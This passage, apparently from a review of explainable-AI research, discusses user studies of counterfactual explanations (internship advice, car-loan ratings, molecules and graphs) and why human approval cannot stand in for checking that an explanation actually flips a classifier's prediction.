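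In a more practical task, people did worse with an explanation they preferred. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos asked participants to advise students whose internship applications had failed. Participants chose courses to improve the students' skills, aiming to get them accepted in as few semesters as possible. The explanation was either a counterfactual, which showed one successful set of skills, or "reason codes", which listed the three most important skills in order.

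In the first experiment, which analysed 100 participants, counterfactuals and reason codes led to similar acceptance rates. The model's inputs didn't include when the courses ran, so in some tasks following the counterfactual took three semesters when another choice of courses would have taken two. In these tasks, participants who saw reason codes found faster plans. Showing two counterfactuals in a later experiment raised the acceptance rate, but reason codes still led to faster plans when the timetable conflicted with the advice. Participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments.

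The counterfactuals in this task were accurate and flipped the prediction, but they led to slower plans because they showed one or two ways to succeed without showing which skills mattered most. Neither a score based on flips and edit sparsity nor a satisfaction survey would reveal this problem.

### No direct evidence for graphs

No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested counterfactual explanations for graphs or molecules. The closest studies tested other kinds of explanation. *GnnXemplar* (2025) asked people to compare written rules with subgraphs as explanations of the same GNN. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) asked chemists 19 questions about explanations that highlighted parts of molecules. It reports that its own explainer, SEAL, matched their chemical understanding better than the seven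 other methods tested.

Results from loan forms may not carry over to graphs. Changing a person's income and debt alters two familiar quantities. Adding two edges to a social network is also two changes, but it could affect people several steps away, and a reader may need to understand the surrounding graph to see why the edges matter.

### Why approval can't replace the correct explanation

The car-loan experiment shows how people can approve of a wrong explanation. Its hidden rule rejected any loan worth more than a quarter of the applicant's annual income, and every applicant had asked for a third. The researchers deliberately left income out of the explanations. They took the suggested changes from the profiles of people who earned enough to be approved, so an explanation might mention a promotion or a different home, neither of which the rule used.

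One participant gave the highest possible rating to an explanation with ten changes, including a promotion from employee to company president. Another rated a different ten-change explanation 6 out of 7 and called it "a solid reason". Making the listed changes while keeping income the same would not have reversed either rejection. The flip test would have revealed this mistake, which the participants had no way to see.

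An explanation can also pass the flip test but mislead people. Suppose a bank's classifier approves incomes above £30,000 in most postcodes but requires £60,000 in one of them. An applicant there earning £40,000 could get the loan by earning more than £60,000 or by living elsewhere. Many people would find the income explanation more reasonable, because banks normally consider income, but only the postcode explanation reveals that the classifier treats that postcode differently. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* cites related evidence that people can trust a model more when its explanations avoid sensitive features such as race and gender.

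Using expert raters doesn't solve this problem. A chemist can judge whether an explanation makes chemical sense, but a classifier may have learned incorrect chemistry. An accurate explanation of that classifier should then look wrong to the chemist, so the chemist's rating has the same flaw as a planted motif.

### What experiments with people can settle

The 2021 review describes experiments by Förster and colleagues in which people rated counterfactuals with two or three changed features much higher than those with one. This is a reason to doubt that fewer edits are always better, but the ratings measure what people like rather than how many edits they can use. To measure use, researchers could give chemists explanations with one, three or ten edits, then test how well the chemists predict the classifier's output for new molecules.

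Counting changed atoms or edges may also be the wrong way to measure the size of an edit. A chemist might see the removal of an NO₂ group as one change, although it removes three atoms and their bonds. If so, a limit on the number of familiar chemical groups changed would suit chemists better than a limit on atoms or edges.

User studies can also show which unrealistic changes bother people. When Choudhury and colleagues gradually increased the suggested changes, participants had clear limits. One wouldn't accept a credit score above 780, because reaching it would take years of on-time payments. Another considered an income rise of more than 20% unrealistic without a new job. But participants chose oddly precise values, such as a monthly income of $5,257.29, about as often as rounded ones. For loan applicants, keeping changes within personal limits should therefore take priority over rounding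 the values.

It is less clear whether people notice inputs unlike the training data, and the 2021 review lists this as an open question. For molecules, researchers could mix real and edited examples, ask chemists which ones are impossible, and compare their answers with the results of RDKit's validity check. If the chemists missed an atom with too many bonds, that would show that explainers need an automatic check for the error, since the molecule would still be impossible.
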